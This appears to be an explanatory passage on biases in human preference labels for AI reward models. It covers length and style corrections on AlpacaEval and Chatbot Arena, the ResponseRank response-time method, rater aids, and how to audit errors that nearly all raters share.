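The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

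The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Against its own standard answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this gain could be chance (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that the corrected judge behaves more like a person, but it doesn't show that the people were right, because Arena voters are themselves drawn to longer answers.

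The method cannot distinguish a bias towards length from real quality that accompanies length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by attacking their own benchmark. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers won 3.7% of comparisons. The correction treated the shortened answers' losses as an effect of length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

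*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) applied the same idea to human votes from Chatbot Arena. It added differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots. Controlling for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The table shows the estimated coefficients, and a larger one means the feature wins more votes.

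| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

If the features have a standard deviation of one, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contain them. The coefficient for length could also shrink if the regression included completeness or sound reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step explanations can make an answer both longer and better, and says that randomised trials are needed.

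Whether a preference for a certain tone is a rater error can depend on the task. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the regression to emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which looks like a bias towards cheerfulness. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In those conversations the negative tone was part of a good answer, so correcting for tone would penalise the model for following instructions.

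According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site stopped controlling for style by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added corrections for two biases in votes from a new format, where a comparison interrupts an ordinary chat. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Screen position has nothing to do with quality, so correcting for it is safe if the order is random. The preference for the same company is harder to interpret, because a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a similar model started.

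Regression is therefore most useful when the developer has designed the data so that the feature varies independently of quality, for instance by asking one model for short and long versions of the same content. Even then, regression estimates an average effect and does not identify which labels are wrong.

### Response time and stated strength

Besides raters' choices, many interfaces record decision times at no extra cost, and a quick decision may mean that one response was clearly better. Researchers can also ask raters whether a preference is slight or clear. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train reward models on such signals.

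Raw response times are hard to compare because some people read faster than others. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within a group, such as choices by the same rater on texts of similar length. It sorts the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices a larger score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Each list ends with an added entry whose gap is fixed at zero, which trains the model to score every chosen response above the rejected one. If a group has only one choice, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

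Suppose a rater makes one choice in 10 seconds and another in 40. If the model's score gaps are 1.7 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the probability of the recorded order is

exp(1.7) / (exp(1.7) + exp(0.5) + 1) × exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 1) = 0.42

If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be 0.17, so training would widen the gap for the fast choice relative to the slow one.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. The table gives the average scores on RewardBench 2.

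| Signal of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random numbers | 47.7% |

Response time did no better than random numbers and worse than no signal, partly because it largely reflects time spent reading. Within raters, it had a typical correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with consensus, which the team used as a stand-in for true preference strength. The negative value means that faster choices had more agreement. This correlation weakened to −0.05 among texts of similar length. Longer texts tended to produce slightly less consensus, so length accounted for part of the weak link between time and consensus. The recorded times also included further questions about each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues think response time may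 work better when raters only have to choose.

The 0.6-point gain from stated strength could easily be chance. Agreement helped more. The team reports that with this signal, the model matched plain Bradley–Terry using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four labels instead of one, so the total number of labels was almost three times as large.

None of these signals measures whether a choice was right. ResponseRank assumes that the recorded choice is correct and adjusts only how strongly the model should prefer it. If four raters quickly and confidently choose a persuasive falsehood, the method gives that falsehood an especially large advantage. Similarly, recordings of where raters look show which passages they read but not whether they believed something false.

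### Better conditions for raters

A developer can also try to prevent errors by giving raters more time, reliable sources, tests to run or written critiques of each answer. Access to tools is not enough. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study could look up facts, but both groups still missed many errors. They had to decide for themselves what to check, and raters have little reason to check the right thing when a wrong answer is well written.

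The way a developer asks the question can change the results too. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* judged documents by choosing the better of two and by scoring each one against a detailed list of criteria. Their direct choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their scores. If the intended order is correct, direct comparison cut the error rate from about 46% to 33%. Direct comparison also took less than half as long.

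Part of that large improvement may not be a gain in accuracy. The document with the higher intended quality was nearly always longer, so choosing by length alone would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. Raters can rely on such an overall impression more easily when comparing documents directly than when using a list of criteria, though a list can miss strengths that its writer did not anticipate. The result therefore supports using comparisons more strongly for broad judgements of quality than for cases where one false statement decides which answer is better.

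A fair test of any aid would randomly assign raters to work with or without it, on pairs with a known winner. With 400 pairs in each group, if the error rate fell from 30% to 20%, the estimated difference would have a standard error of 3 points, so a fairly small test could detect it. The test needs known winners because an aid can increase agreement without reducing error. If every rater reads the same critique and it misses a false claim, they may all trust the answer more than they would have without the critique. This is a particular risk when the critique comes from a language model trained on the same kind of labels, because the model may miss the same errors as the raters.

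### Errors that nearly all raters share

Suppose a false answer is so persuasive that 95% of raters prefer it to the true one. Different sources of information would show very different things about this error.

| Source | What the developer would see | Can it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checks or verified answers | The reference contradicts 95% of the labels | Yes, unless the experts believe the falsehood too |
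| Edits that keep the content | How much length or tone attracts raters | Only a possible cause |
| Edits that insert a false claim | Raters choose the answer known to be wrong | Yes, for the kinds of error inserted |
| Regression on style | Perhaps a link between style and choices | No, because a shared taste looks the same |
| Time, stated strength and agreement | Fast, confident and nearly unanimous choices | No, and they make the label look reliable |
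| Better conditions | Raters change their choice after checking | Yes, if the aid leads them to the false claim |

The cheap methods can still help a developer decide which pairs experts should check. If edited pairs show that raters favor a confident tone, the developer can concentrate the audit on specialist questions where the chosen answer sounds more confident than the rejected one. Experts also need to check some unanimous pairs, even though most of those checks will confirm the label, because checking only disputed pairs would miss the errors on which raters agree. If 5% of unanimous labels are wrong, 400 checks would find about 20 errors and estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points.
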